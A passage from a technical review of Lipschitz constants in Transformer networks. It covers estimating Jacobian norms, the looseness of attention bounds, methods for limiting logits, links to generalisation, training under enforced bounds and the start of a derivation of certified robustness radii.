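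The local Lipschitz constant at an input is the spectral norm of the Jacobian there, but the Jacobian is often too large to store. For an attention layer with 100 tokens of 768 coordinates, it has 76,800 rows and columns, or about 5.9 billion entries. Castin and colleagues use power iteration to avoid forming the full matrix.

1. Choose a random change u to the tokens, of length 1.
2. Multiply u by the Jacobian J and then by its transpose. Ordinary training software can compute both products without forming J.
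3. Rescale the result to length 1 and go back to step 2.

Each round stretches u most along J's most sensitive direction, so u turns towards that direction and the length of Ju approaches the spectral norm. If J has singular values 3 and 2, and u starts with equal components along the two singular directions, the successive estimates are 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97.

The estimates approach 3 from below, so stopping early gives a value slightly too small. A more serious limitation is that each estimate applies to a single input, so even the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst case.

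ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Khromov and Singh worked out that finding the largest Jacobian norm over all these images, at one moment in training, takes almost as much computation as training the network. They used 200,000 images for ResNet50 and 50,000 for a Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats patches of an image as tokens.

### How far the bounds lie above the measurements

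Castin and colleagues measured the Lipschitz constants of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2, using extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they ran ten extracts through the model and measured the constant at the vectors that reached the layer. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the number of tokens. Their bound grows like the square root, which increases by a factor of 7.1 between 2 and 100 tokens, while the fourth root increases by a factor of 2.7.

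They did reach the square-root rate with constructed inputs, in which all the tokens but one share the same vector. For BERT, these tokens were about as long as real ones. For the untrained GPT-2, they had length 100, whereas real tokens had length 27.7, and shorter tokens gave slower growth. GPT-2's normalisation layers would never output tokens of length 100, so the GPT-2 test shows that the bound is tight but gives little evidence of how the network behaves in use.

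In pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than the square root of n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the maximum norm of the token vectors stays fixed as n varies. In GPT-2, the typical norm changes with the length of the text, which Castin and colleagues attribute to the model's learned position encodings.

Growth rates test only how the bound depends on n, the number of tokens. The tightened bound is ‖V‖ · √n · (1 + 2t), where t limits the size of the logits. For n = 100 and t = 100, the square root contributes a factor of 10 and the logit term a factor of 201, so the logit term could be loose by a much larger factor.

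The softmax bound of ½ is far closer to its measured maximum. Nair took attention logits from trained models, added small random changes and recorded the largest ratio of the change in attention weights to the change in logits. On 100 prompts from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the maximum was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. It stayed below ½ for three sizes of ViT on both image collections.

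A random change rarely points in the worst direction when a token has hundreds of logits. The language models may get so close to ½ because they mask later tokens, which leaves the second token of a prompt with only two logits. Nair's test on CartPole, a control task with two possible actions, fits this explanation. The measured value was 1.9996, and the proved limit was 2.

These maxima are poor estimates for a typical token. If a token attends evenly to 200 others, its softmax constant is 1/200, and the global bound is 100 times too high. Yudin and colleagues therefore compared three formulas that use the actual attention weights. Across all heads and layers of ViT-L, a large vision transformer, they reported average relative errors of 0.035 for their own formula, 0.85 for one based on row sums and 20.19 for one that uses only the largest weight. The table converts these errors to ratios,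 with x₁ and x₂ as the two largest weights.

| Bound | Measured on | Bound divided by measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ½ for all inputs | GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, largest value | 1.0002 and 1.001 |
| Softmax, x₁ · (1 − x₁ + x₂) | ViT-L, average | 1.035 |
| Softmax, 2x₁ · (1 − x₁) | ViT-L, average | 1.85 |
| Softmax, x₁ | ViT-L, average | 21.2 |
| Attention layer, growing as √n | BERT, 2 to 100 tokens | grows by a factor of 2.7 over this range |

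The error of 20.19 comes from concentrated attention. If two tokens have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the true softmax constant is 0.0198, but using only the largest weight gives 0.99, 50 times too high. The row-sum formula is exact here. It gives about twice the true constant when attention is uniform, or when one token dominates and many others share the rest evenly. The average ratio of 1.85 therefore suggests that such patterns are common in ViT-L.

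Yudin and colleagues also compared bounds for whole attention layers of ViT-L on ImageNet images. Their bound was tighter than the √n bound of Castin and colleagues and than an older bound containing the factor n(n + 1), which is 39,006 for 197 tokens. Their bound may grow with n, but its softmax constants were small enough to keep it below the other two.

### How large logits get in language models

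Developers of large language models often monitor a simpler quantity, the largest attention logit in each head. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum of about 4,800 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured on 24 prompts. The largest logit exceeded 100 in between 26 and 28 heads. These heads put most of their attention on one token, and bias terms in the queries and keys produce their large logits. Further training with any of three optimisers changed the overall maximum by at most 1 per cent.

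A large logit doesn't imply a large Lipschitz constant, since one-hot attention barely responds to a small change. Adding 4,800 to every logit of a token doesn't change its attention weights. But a bound based only on the size of the logits must also hold for logits that make attention more sensitive. With t = 4,800 and 100 tokens, the √n bound is about 96,000 · ‖V‖.

Logits are usually limited to keep training stable. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, describe how queries and keys can grow in norm during training until the logits saturate the softmax. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) recounts an earlier case in which near one-hot attention accompanied a diverging training loss. The aim is to keep the softmax responsive so that gradients don't vanish, which is different from the motive behind the Lipschitz bounds.

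### Three ways to limit them

Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm to every query and key before taking their dot product. Tao and colleagues list OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 does too. For heads with 128 coordinates, no logit can exceed √128, or about 11.3, when RMSNorm's learned factors are all 1. These factors can grow during training, and if they reach 3 for both queries and keys, the limit rises to about 102. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest logit of a normalised model rose slowly during training and then levelled off, as expected if only these factors were growing.

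Soft capping replaces a logit s by c · tanh(s/c), which lies between −c and c. *Gemma 2* (2024) uses c = 50 for attention logits and c = 30 for the scores of the final layer. With a cap of 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9 and a logit of 100 becomes 48.2.

The third method, QK-Clip, changes the weights instead. After an update, if the largest logit a head has produced exceeds a threshold, QK-Clip rescales that head's query and key matrices to reduce its logits. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 125, all the head's logits are multiplied by 0.8. The method comes from the report on the language model Kimi K2, which used a threshold of 100. The language model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses it because logits grew under Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises each weight update.

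*DriveZero* (2026) uses a logit threshold of 1,000 in a driving model, where the largest measured logit was 995. It gives two reasons for the threshold: spikes in the training loss and errors after conversion to 16-bit numbers. Between 512 and 1,024, 16-bit numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding can shift a logit by up to 0.25 and multiply its exponential by 1.28. Around 4,800 they are 4 apart, and rounding can multiply the exponential by 7.4. Large logits are therefore a problem on low-precision hardware even when the inputs don't change.

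The best method depends on the training setup. In *QK-Normed MLA*, a model with QK-Clip stayed near the clipping threshold and had more gradient spikes than the normalised model. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tested thresholds of 30 and 100 on models with about 100 million parameters and found clipping unstable at high learning rates. In the same paper, adjusting the learning rates of the query and key matrices was enough to control the largest logit.

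Normalisation (with its learned factors fixed) and soft capping limit the logits for every input, but QK-Clip responds only to logits that occurred during training, so an unusual prompt can produce logits above its threshold.

None of the three methods guarantees a small Lipschitz constant, because limiting the size of a logit doesn't limit its slope. In the earlier example of dot-product attention with the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the output of the first token had a derivative of about 6,667. Soft capping leaves this derivative unchanged, because the first token's logits are all zero and tanh has slope 1 at zero. Query-key normalisation raises it to about 67,000, because RMSNorm with a safeguard of κ = 10⁻⁶ under the square root multiplies small movements near zero by 1,000. This input is artificial, since it needs a query very close to zero, but a proof has to cover it.

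None of the three methods changes the value matrices either, so L_v can still grow. Normalisation also doesn't lower the softmax constant, since a token with two equal leading logits reaches nearly ½ however small those logits are. Nair measured 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, which belongs to a family that uses query-key normalisation.

### Do networks with smaller constants generalise better?

Luo and colleagues summarise the common expectation that a smaller Lipschitz constant makes a function smoother and so reduces overfitting. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the largest test of such ideas in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on small images and compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap. Their main experiment used three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, for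 a total of 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at nearly the same low training loss so that differences in fit would not explain the results.

Their main statistic is Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. A good measure should have a correlation close to 1. They also calculated the correlation within groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

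| Measure | All networks | Average over the seven settings | Lowest for one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms, as in Bartlett and colleagues' bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 (depth) |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 (learning rate) |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 (dropout) |

The spectral measure ranks about 23 per cent of pairs correctly, much worse than guessing, and its correlation is negative for each of the seven settings. Depth is the clearest case. Each extra layer multiplies the product by another norm, so four extra layers with norms of 2 multiply it by 16, but the deeper networks in this experiment usually had smaller generalisation gaps.

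These correlations show that the product bound is a poor predictor of generalisation. They do not show whether the true Lipschitz constant is also a poor predictor, because the product can exceed it by many orders of magnitude. Two other measures predict generalisation better than the bound: the path norm, which combines the weights along all routes through the network, and sharpness, which measures how little the weights can change before the training error rises. Because sharpness concerns sensitivity to the weights, its success is not evidence that sensitivity to the input is linked to generalisation.

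*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises such averages because they can hide failures, and argues for judging a measure by its worst result across a family of conditions. The last column of the table is a rough version of this test. Sharpness and the path norm both stay positive, though the path norm only barely does.

### Width, training time and label noise

Khromov and Singh got a more favourable result when they varied only the width of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. As width increased, the test loss peaked near the point where the network could just fit the training data, then fell, a pattern called double descent. Their lower and upper estimates of the Lipschitz constant rose and fell with the test loss, and they saw similar trends in fully connected networks and ViTs. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks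 and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same pattern for convolutional networks and ResNets.

This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that their spectral measure had a correlation of −0.240 with the generalisation gap when only width changed. One likely reason is that nearly all their networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so they don't cover the range around the peak. The relation could be positive across the peak and weakly negative beyond it.

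The constant also changes during training. In fully connected networks trained on a small synthetic dataset, Khromov and Singh's lower estimate of it grew by a factor of 63 at width 256 and 40 at width 65,536. The estimate also grew in ResNet50 and a ViT on ImageNet. Training makes predictions far better, but it can also widen the gap between training and test performance, since an untrained network does about equally badly on both. A larger constant can therefore accompany both better predictions and a larger generalisation gap.

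*Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) plots the generalisation gap against a Lipschitz upper bound after each epoch for neural ODEs, which transform their input continuously instead of in separate layers. On two image datasets, larger bounds went with larger gaps. But the number of epochs also increases throughout training, so it could correlate with the gap just as well. Khromov and Singh derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows in proportion to the number of training steps times the learning rate.

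Their experiments with wrong labels show that the relation can reverse. They shuffled between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. The Lipschitz constant rose with the amount of noise while the network could still memorise the labels, and then fell. If labels are pure noise and a network can't memorise them, it does best by giving the same output for every input. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant of zero and almost no generalisation gap, but its predictions are useless.

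For language models, Tao and colleagues make an indirect comparison by training Transformers with and without query-key normalisation on the same data and reporting the average cross-entropy loss (lower is better).

| Parameters | Training loss without / with normalisation | Validation loss without / with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.86 / 3.78 | 4.19 / 4.10 |
| 760 million | 2.79 / 2.79 | 3.16 / 3.16 |
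| 7 billion | 2.25 / 2.24 | 2.89 / 2.90 |

Normalisation helped the smallest model on both measures, but it barely changed the difference between training and validation loss at any size. That difference is an imperfect measure of generalisation, because some of the validation texts come from different sources than the training data. These results therefore provide no evidence that limiting logits improves generalisation, though the experiment didn't measure Lipschitz constants.

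Tao and colleagues also swapped the lengths of keys between texts while keeping their directions fixed. This raised the loss of a 190-million-parameter model by 0.188 without normalisation and by 0.00012 with it. The unnormalised model's predictions depended on the key lengths, so limiting the logits can remove useful information as well as excess sensitivity.

### Why correlation can't show that the constant causes the gap

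Suppose networks of width 100, 200 and 400 have Lipschitz constants of 30, 20 and 10 and generalisation gaps of 15, 10 and 5 percentage points. The rank correlation between the constant and the gap is 1, but width alone could determine the gap. In that case, lowering the constant at a fixed width would not reduce the gap.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by scoring how much a measure reveals about the gap once some settings are known, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The spectral measure scored 0.22 when the batch size was known but only 0.08 when the depth was known, so a large part of its information was about depth. With the least favourable choice of up to two known settings, it scored 0.036, compared with 0.054 for sharpness. They couldn't hold all seven settings fixed because that would have left no variation to analyse.

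Changing the constant directly gives clearer evidence. Rescaling a classifier's last weight matrix, as in the earlier example about margins, changes the constant but not the gap in error rates, so the constant alone can't determine that gap.

Another intervention is to train a network under a limit on its constant, but Jiang and colleagues point out two difficulties. The limit can make optimisation harder, so a bad result may reflect poor training. The optimiser may also already tend to find solutions with a small value of the measure, in which case a limit would add little even if the measure affected generalisation.

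## Training experiments: limiting the constants and testing the predicted rates

Researchers first limited the Lipschitz constants of only a Transformer's attention layers, then of the whole network at the start of training, and since 2025 of the whole network throughout training. Alokhina and Li instead tested how quickly a Transformer's output settles as the number of tokens grows.

### Early attempts: L2 attention and LipsFormer

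Kim and colleagues trained Transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and changed the attention one step at a time. Replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance hardly affected the test loss. Using the same matrix for queries and keys, as the Lipschitz proof requires, raised it slightly. They then divided each attention layer by its proven bound, which guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when distance is measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. This raised the loss more at a given depth, but adding layers largely offset the increase.

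The table shows the test losses when they kept the learning rate fixed (lower is better).

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2, shared query and key matrix | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

Models with dot-product attention and more than 10 layers failed to train at a fixed learning rate. Both L2 versions trained with up to 18 layers, the most that fitted on one GPU. The limit somewhat reduced accuracy for a given number of layers but made deep models easier to train. It covered only the attention layers, so these experiments don't give a small bound for a whole network.

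In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed four parts of an image Transformer so that the whole network has a finite Lipschitz constant when training begins.

- CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, as LayerNorm does, but doesn't divide by their spread.
- The attention logit is the cosine of the angle between query and key, multiplied by a scale factor.
- Each residual connection multiplies the block's output by a small learned factor α, initially 0.1 or 0.2, before adding it to the input.
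- Weight matrices in the convolutions and feed-forward layers start with a spectral norm of 1.

If a network has M blocks, each with a constant of at most κ, and α = 1/M, its bound is (1 + κ/M)^M, which is at most e^κ at any depth. But κ can be very large, because the bound for cosine attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Training can also increase the weights and α, and Qi and colleagues didn't restrict either after initialisation.

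The smallest LipsFormer reached 83.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7 for the similar-sized CSwin Transformer. The model trained without warm-up, the usual period of low learning rates at the start of training. In shorter runs, putting LayerNorm back prevented convergence, and both dot-product attention and an initial α of 0.4 made training diverge. These results are good evidence that the changes stabilise training. They are weaker evidence that the changes improve accuracy, because LipsFormer also has extra convolution layers. Removing those layers lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, slightly more than LipsFormer's 0.8-point advantage over CSwin.

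### Keeping every weight matrix under a limit

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a limit after every training step. They measured a vector by its RMS norm, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates, and a matrix by the largest factor by which it can scale that norm. For a square matrix, this factor is the spectral norm.

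Their choice of optimiser matters because it determines how far one step can push a matrix past the limit. AdamW, the usual optimiser, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate η. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the spectral norm of such a step can be anywhere from about 28η to 768η, depending on the pattern of signs. Muon makes all singular values of the step nearly equal, so its spectral norm is about η. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks a matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at each step, then guarantees a limit. A norm of w becomes at most

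w · (1 − λη) + η,

which is smaller than w whenever w exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 can never exceed 10.

Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with methods that enforce a chosen limit directly. Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 1 and ½ and the limit is 2. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by 2, leaving 2, ½ and ¼. An ideal cap would change only the largest value, leaving 2, 1 and ½, but computing singular values at every step is slow. Their *spectral soft cap* approximates the ideal cap by applying the polynomials x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all singular values at once, where α sets the strength of the cap. This needs only matrix multiplications, because the singular values of WWᵀW are the cubes of those of W. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while 1 falls to 0.97 and 0.1 barely changes. Newhouse and colleagues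 prove that some α always offsets the largest increase a Muon step can cause, and they find it by solving a quartic equation.

In 2,400 training runs of small image classifiers and small language models, Muon gave lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. An image classifier trained using Muon with a soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while one trained using AdamW with weight decay had the same accuracy of about 45 per cent but a bound of 7,619. Because these two runs differed in both the optimiser and the use of the cap, comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two.

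### From weight limits to a bound on the network

Limiting the matrices is not enough, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant and residual connections add to the bound. Newhouse and colleagues adopted two changes from earlier work by Large and colleagues.

In a model with 24 residual connections, each one becomes a weighted average of 23/24 of its input and 1/24 of the block's output. If the block has Lipschitz constant L, the combination has a constant of at most 23/24 + L/24, which is 1 when L = 1. An ordinary residual connection would give a bound of 2 for the same block.

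The attention logits use a factor of 1/d instead of 1/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. If these vectors have an RMS norm of at most 1, their dot product can be as large as d, so the new factor keeps every logit between −1 and 1. Write Δq, Δk and Δv for the largest changes in any query, key and value, and q, k and v for the largest norms. The two-path argument then limits the change in the output to

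Δv + v · k · Δq + v · q · Δk.

When all norms are at most 1, this is at most Δq + Δk + Δv. A change in a token affects its query, key and value together, so Newhouse and colleagues divide the output by 3 to bring the constant back to 1.

They also removed LayerNorm, query-key normalisation and soft capping, and capped the RMS norm of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) at 1. Computing the bound for the whole network then takes two passes through the layers. The first finds the largest possible norm of the hidden states at each layer. The second uses these norms to bound each block and combines the results with the residual rule.

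The published formula for feed-forward layers has a small error. The layers' activation function, GeLU, has a maximum slope of 1.1289, so dividing it by 1.1289 gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1. The formula mistakenly divides the layer's bound by 1.1289 again. Correcting this would multiply the largest bound below by at most 4.3 and raise a bound of 10 to about 10.6, so the error doesn't affect the conclusions.

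### Small bounds on Shakespeare, enormous ones on web text

The smaller language models had about 2 million parameters and predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. One with a bound below 2 reached a validation accuracy of 60 per cent and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, although it was larger and trained for more steps. The comparison shows that a small Transformer with a small proven bound can do the task well, but not that the limit improved the model, because the baseline, which used AdamW, may not have been well tuned. The lowest loss in the experiment, 1.20, came with a bound of 6.02.

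The larger models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of web text. Their baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time.

| Limit on each matrix | Bound on the network | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest entry in a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
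| 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, spectral normalisation | 10^134 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16, spectral normalisation | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, no limit after the start | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

The difference between the baseline and the model with a bound of 10 is larger than their accuracies suggest. The baseline's loss of 3.28 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27, compared with about 1 in 156 for the bounded model, whose loss was 5.05. A bounded model matched the baseline only with a huge bound and four times as much training text.

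The weight limits may not account for all of the lost accuracy, because Newhouse and colleagues also removed several features that the speedrun baseline relies on. The natural control, the modified architecture without weight limits, diverged. Stable training is therefore the clearest benefit of the limits in this experiment, where they replaced all the usual stability measures. The results are weaker evidence about generalisation, because the comparison covers validation performance but not the gap between training and validation loss.

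The LipsFormer bound in the last row is probably too low. Newhouse and colleagues trained their own version and calculated its bound using 128, the length of each head's vectors, where Qi and colleagues use the number of tokens. A longer text would give an even larger bound.

A likely reason for the poor result with a bound of 10 is that the model can't focus its attention. If all logits lie between −1 and 1, no token can receive more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Among 1,000 tokens, the most relevant one gets at most 0.7 per cent of the attention. Collins and colleagues' result on in-context learning is consistent with this explanation, since the best predictor often needs a large logit scale. Newhouse and colleagues didn't test the explanation, but accuracy rose when they raised the limit on the matrices to 8 or 16, which allows much larger logits.

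### Why a bound of 10^264 need not mean a huge constant

The bound of 10^264 assumes the worst case in every layer at once. If every matrix has a norm of 16, an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it can together make the hidden states about 47 times larger. After 11 such pairs, the upper limit on their RMS norm is about 10^18. The attention bound multiplies the norm of the values by the norm of the queries or keys, which gives about 10^39 for the last attention layer. The network's bound is the product of the bounds for all its layers.

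In a sample of 393,000 tokens, no entry of any hidden state exceeded 160, so the RMS norms were at most 160 too. Using 160 instead of the theoretical norms in every layer would remove much of the excess, but the calculation would still give more than 10^100 because, like any product bound, it ignores misalignment between layers.

A function with bounded outputs can still be steep, so small hidden states don't prove that the true Lipschitz constant is small. Newhouse and colleagues didn't report a lower bound from Jacobian norms, so the true constant could lie anywhere in an enormous range.

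Only a proven Lipschitz bound can support a certificate. If a model's decision can't change until its class scores move by 1, a bound of 10^264 guarantees the decision only for input changes smaller than 10^−264. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the guarantee has no practical value.

Even the bound of 10 is too loose to limit the effect of replacing a word. Token embeddings have an RMS norm of at most 1, so replacing one token moves its embedding by up to 2, and the bound allows the class scores to move by up to 20. But the scores for any two texts differ by at most about 16 anyway, because the final hidden states have a norm of at most about 1 and the model multiplies its class scores by 8. The bound is informative only when an embedding moves much less than the distance between two tokens, and someone typing text can't make changes that small.

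### Follow-up work in 2026

Later papers have mostly used limits on the weights to control training. Muon limits the size of each step but not the sum of the steps. *Musec* (2026) reports that spectral norms rose to between 300 and 400 when a medium-sized NanoGPT model was trained with plain Muon at a high learning rate. Clipping only the query and key matrices left the norms of the other matrices large, while clipping singular values inside the optimiser kept all norms below 10.

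*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) goes further and holds each matrix at an RMS norm of exactly 1. Its training steps leave the direction that the matrix stretches most unchanged, so if the steps are small enough, the largest singular value stays the same without rescaling. The model with a bound of 10 has the same limit on its matrices, but this limit bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole Transformer only if the attention and residual connections also change.

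*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies the weight-decay limits of about 1/λ per matrix to get a bound for the whole network. With λ = 0.1 and 12 matrices, the product is 10^12, so guaranteed limits on each matrix can still give a very weak guarantee for the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on certifiable networks, concludes that Lipschitz Transformers are currently better suited to stable training than to certification. It leaves open whether a network needs the Lipschitz property to train well.

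### What a limit costs in principle

The accuracy lost in these experiments could come from the limit itself or from the architecture and training method. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) addresses part of this question by proving that one Transformer design can approximate every function whose Lipschitz constant is within a given limit.

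Their feed-forward layer computes x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ at most 2/‖W‖². In one dimension its slope is either 1 or 1 − τW², and the condition on τ keeps both between −1 and 1. The attention layer similarly subtracts η times an attention average from the token x, where the same matrix A determines both the logits and the values. The derivative of that average is a variance, as in the proof that dot-product attention has no global constant, so a small enough η keeps the layer's slope between −1 and 1.

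For example, if A = 1, the context is 0, 10 and −10, and x = 0, then the variance is about 67 and η may be at most 2/10² = 0.02. At that limit, the slope of the layer is 1 − 0.02 × 67, or about −0.33, whereas ordinary attention with this fixed context has a slope of about 67.

The theorem treats the context as a distribution of tokens, so the number of tokens doesn't matter. It applies to any function that maps inputs in a bounded region to a single number, with Lipschitz constant 1 in the token x and some constant C in the context, measured by the earth mover's distance. For any error tolerance, some Transformer of this design has the same two limits and approximates the function within that tolerance everywhere. These limits therefore rule out only functions that are too steep. For instance, no model with a constant below 10 can output 0 and 1 for two inputs 0.1 apart.

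This is an existence result, and it doesn't estimate the depth or width needed. The safe η for each layer depends on how far its inputs can spread, which Furuya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to determine. The design alone doesn't guarantee the final limits, because its input and output matrices may have norms above 1. The proof builds complicated functions from maxima and minima of simpler ones, and it doesn't extend directly to outputs with several coordinates, such as a language model's class scores.

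A different kind of cost arises when a model fits noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with P parameters that fits m training examples with D coordinates below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(mD / P).

The result assumes the weights aren't extremely large and the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means any Lipschitz function of an input stays close to its average with high probability. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. A function with Lipschitz constant L then varies by only about L/√D around its average, so the chance that one fixed function fits the noise in m labels is roughly e^(−mD/L²). A model with P parameters can represent about e^P distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit the noise, P must be at least about mD/L², which gives the bound that L must be at least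 about √(mD/P).

With 10,000 examples of 1,000 coordinates each, about 10,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels. A model with 100,000 parameters that fits them must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and reaching a constant near 1 takes about 10 million parameters. Smooth fitting therefore needs about D times as many parameters as fitting alone, where D is the number of coordinates per example.

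*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the data, which weakens the lower bound to √(m/P). *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises another lower bound from the same line of work, one that grows like m^(1/D). It arises because many points in a bounded region must lie close together, so noisy labels force steep slopes between neighbours. For a million examples, m^(1/D) is about 4 in ten dimensions but only about 1.01 in a thousand.

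Neither lower bound explains the poor accuracy of the 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10. That model hadn't learned enough of the predictable structure in its training text, and with a loss of 5.05, it was far from fitting the noise.

### Testing the rate for larger inputs

Alokhina and Li tested a prediction about inputs whose tokens are random samples from a continuous object, such as points on a surface. They proved that the difference between a Transformer's outputs on n sampled tokens and on the whole object shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(D+2)) + n^(−ρ), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the dimension of the object and ρ describes how quickly the positional encoding converges as n grows.

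The experiments used a Transformer with one attention layer, mean pooling and a small output network, and kept the spectral norm of every matrix at 1 or below. The point clouds came from a single model of a person in ModelNet40. The graphs came from a rule that makes edges likely within each of two groups of nodes and unlikely between them. Neither object can be fed to the network in full, so a dense sample of each served as the reference. For each smaller sample, a Transformer was trained to maximise the difference between its outputs on that sample and on the reference. This approximates the worst case over the hypothesis class, which the theorem bounds.

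| | Point clouds | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the object | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens in the reference | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens in the smaller samples | 2,800 to 5,000 | 800 to 2,000 |
| Predicted slope | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Slope of the mean difference | −0.29 | −0.38 |
| Slope of the mean plus one standard deviation | −0.28 | −0.33 |

The slopes are the exponents of n, because a power of n is a straight line on a log-log plot. The theorem gives an upper bound, so a somewhat steeper fall is consistent with it.

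The range of n is too narrow for a strong test. For the point clouds, n varied by a factor of 1.8. Over that range, a slope of −0.25 gives a fall of 13.5 per cent and a slope of −0.29 gives a fall of 15.5 per cent. Even a slope of −0.5, the usual rate for the average of independent samples, would give a fall of only 25 per cent. For the graphs, n varied by a factor of 2.5.

The finite reference also has a sampling error of its own, which doesn't shrink as n grows and so flattens the curve. If this error is independent of the error in the smaller samples, a true rate of n^(−0.42) for the point clouds would appear as a slope of about −0.29. The close match with the prediction could therefore be partly due to the set-up. Gradient-based training may also have missed the worst Transformer, and it searched only very small networks, whereas the theorem covers all logit functions under the limit.

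The slopes also don't test the constants in front of the rate. For K layers, the theorem's constants contain a factor of 16^(K+1), which is 256 for one layer. With n = 5,000 points, 256 · n^(−1/4) is about 30, while two outputs of a network whose constants and features are at most 1 can differ by at most 2. Ignoring the remaining factors, the bound would fall below 2 only above about 270 million points. All the models had one layer, so the experiment also doesn't test how the error grows with depth.

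In another experiment, Alokhina and Li compared two positional encodings for graphs. One was the length of the shortest path between two nodes. The other was n times the probability that a three-step random walk leads from one node to the other. A Transformer had to distinguish graphs with two separate groups of nodes from graphs in which every edge had the same probability of 0.3. It trained on graphs with 400 to 1,600 nodes and was tested on graphs with 5,000. (The appendix instead gives 100 to 1,500 nodes for training and 10,000 for testing.) The difference between training and test loss was much smaller with the random-walk encoding, especially when the training graphs were small.

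Their explanation is that the scaled random-walk probability settles to a fixed value as a graph grows, while the shortest-path distance does not. If each edge exists with probability ½, two nodes are at distance 1 half the time and further apart otherwise, however large the graph is.

Shortest paths in this experiment also change with graph size. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.9 if they are in the same group and 0.001 if they are in different groups. In a graph of 400 nodes, about 70 per cent of pairs from different groups are at distance 3. A graph of 5,000 nodes has many more routes, so about 99 per cent of such pairs are at distance 2 or less. A model may learn from small graphs that a distance of 3 indicates different groups, but that distance is rare in the large graphs. The result is consistent with the theorem, whose bound shrinks to zero only if the encoding settles as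 n grows, but it comes from a single task, and the encodings also differ in how much they reveal about the graph.

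## Robustness: certificates and attacks

An attacker looks for a small change to an input that changes a classifier's decision. The decision changes only when another class's score overtakes the highest one. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input, so it can guarantee that no sufficiently small input change will alter the decision.

### From a margin to a certified radius

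Suppose a classifier's vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. Let M be the margin at some input, defined as the gap between the two highest class scores.

1. Moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most L · r.
2. The gap between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has entries 1 and −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap changes by at most √2 · L · r.
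3. The decision cannot change as long as √2 · L · r is smaller than M.

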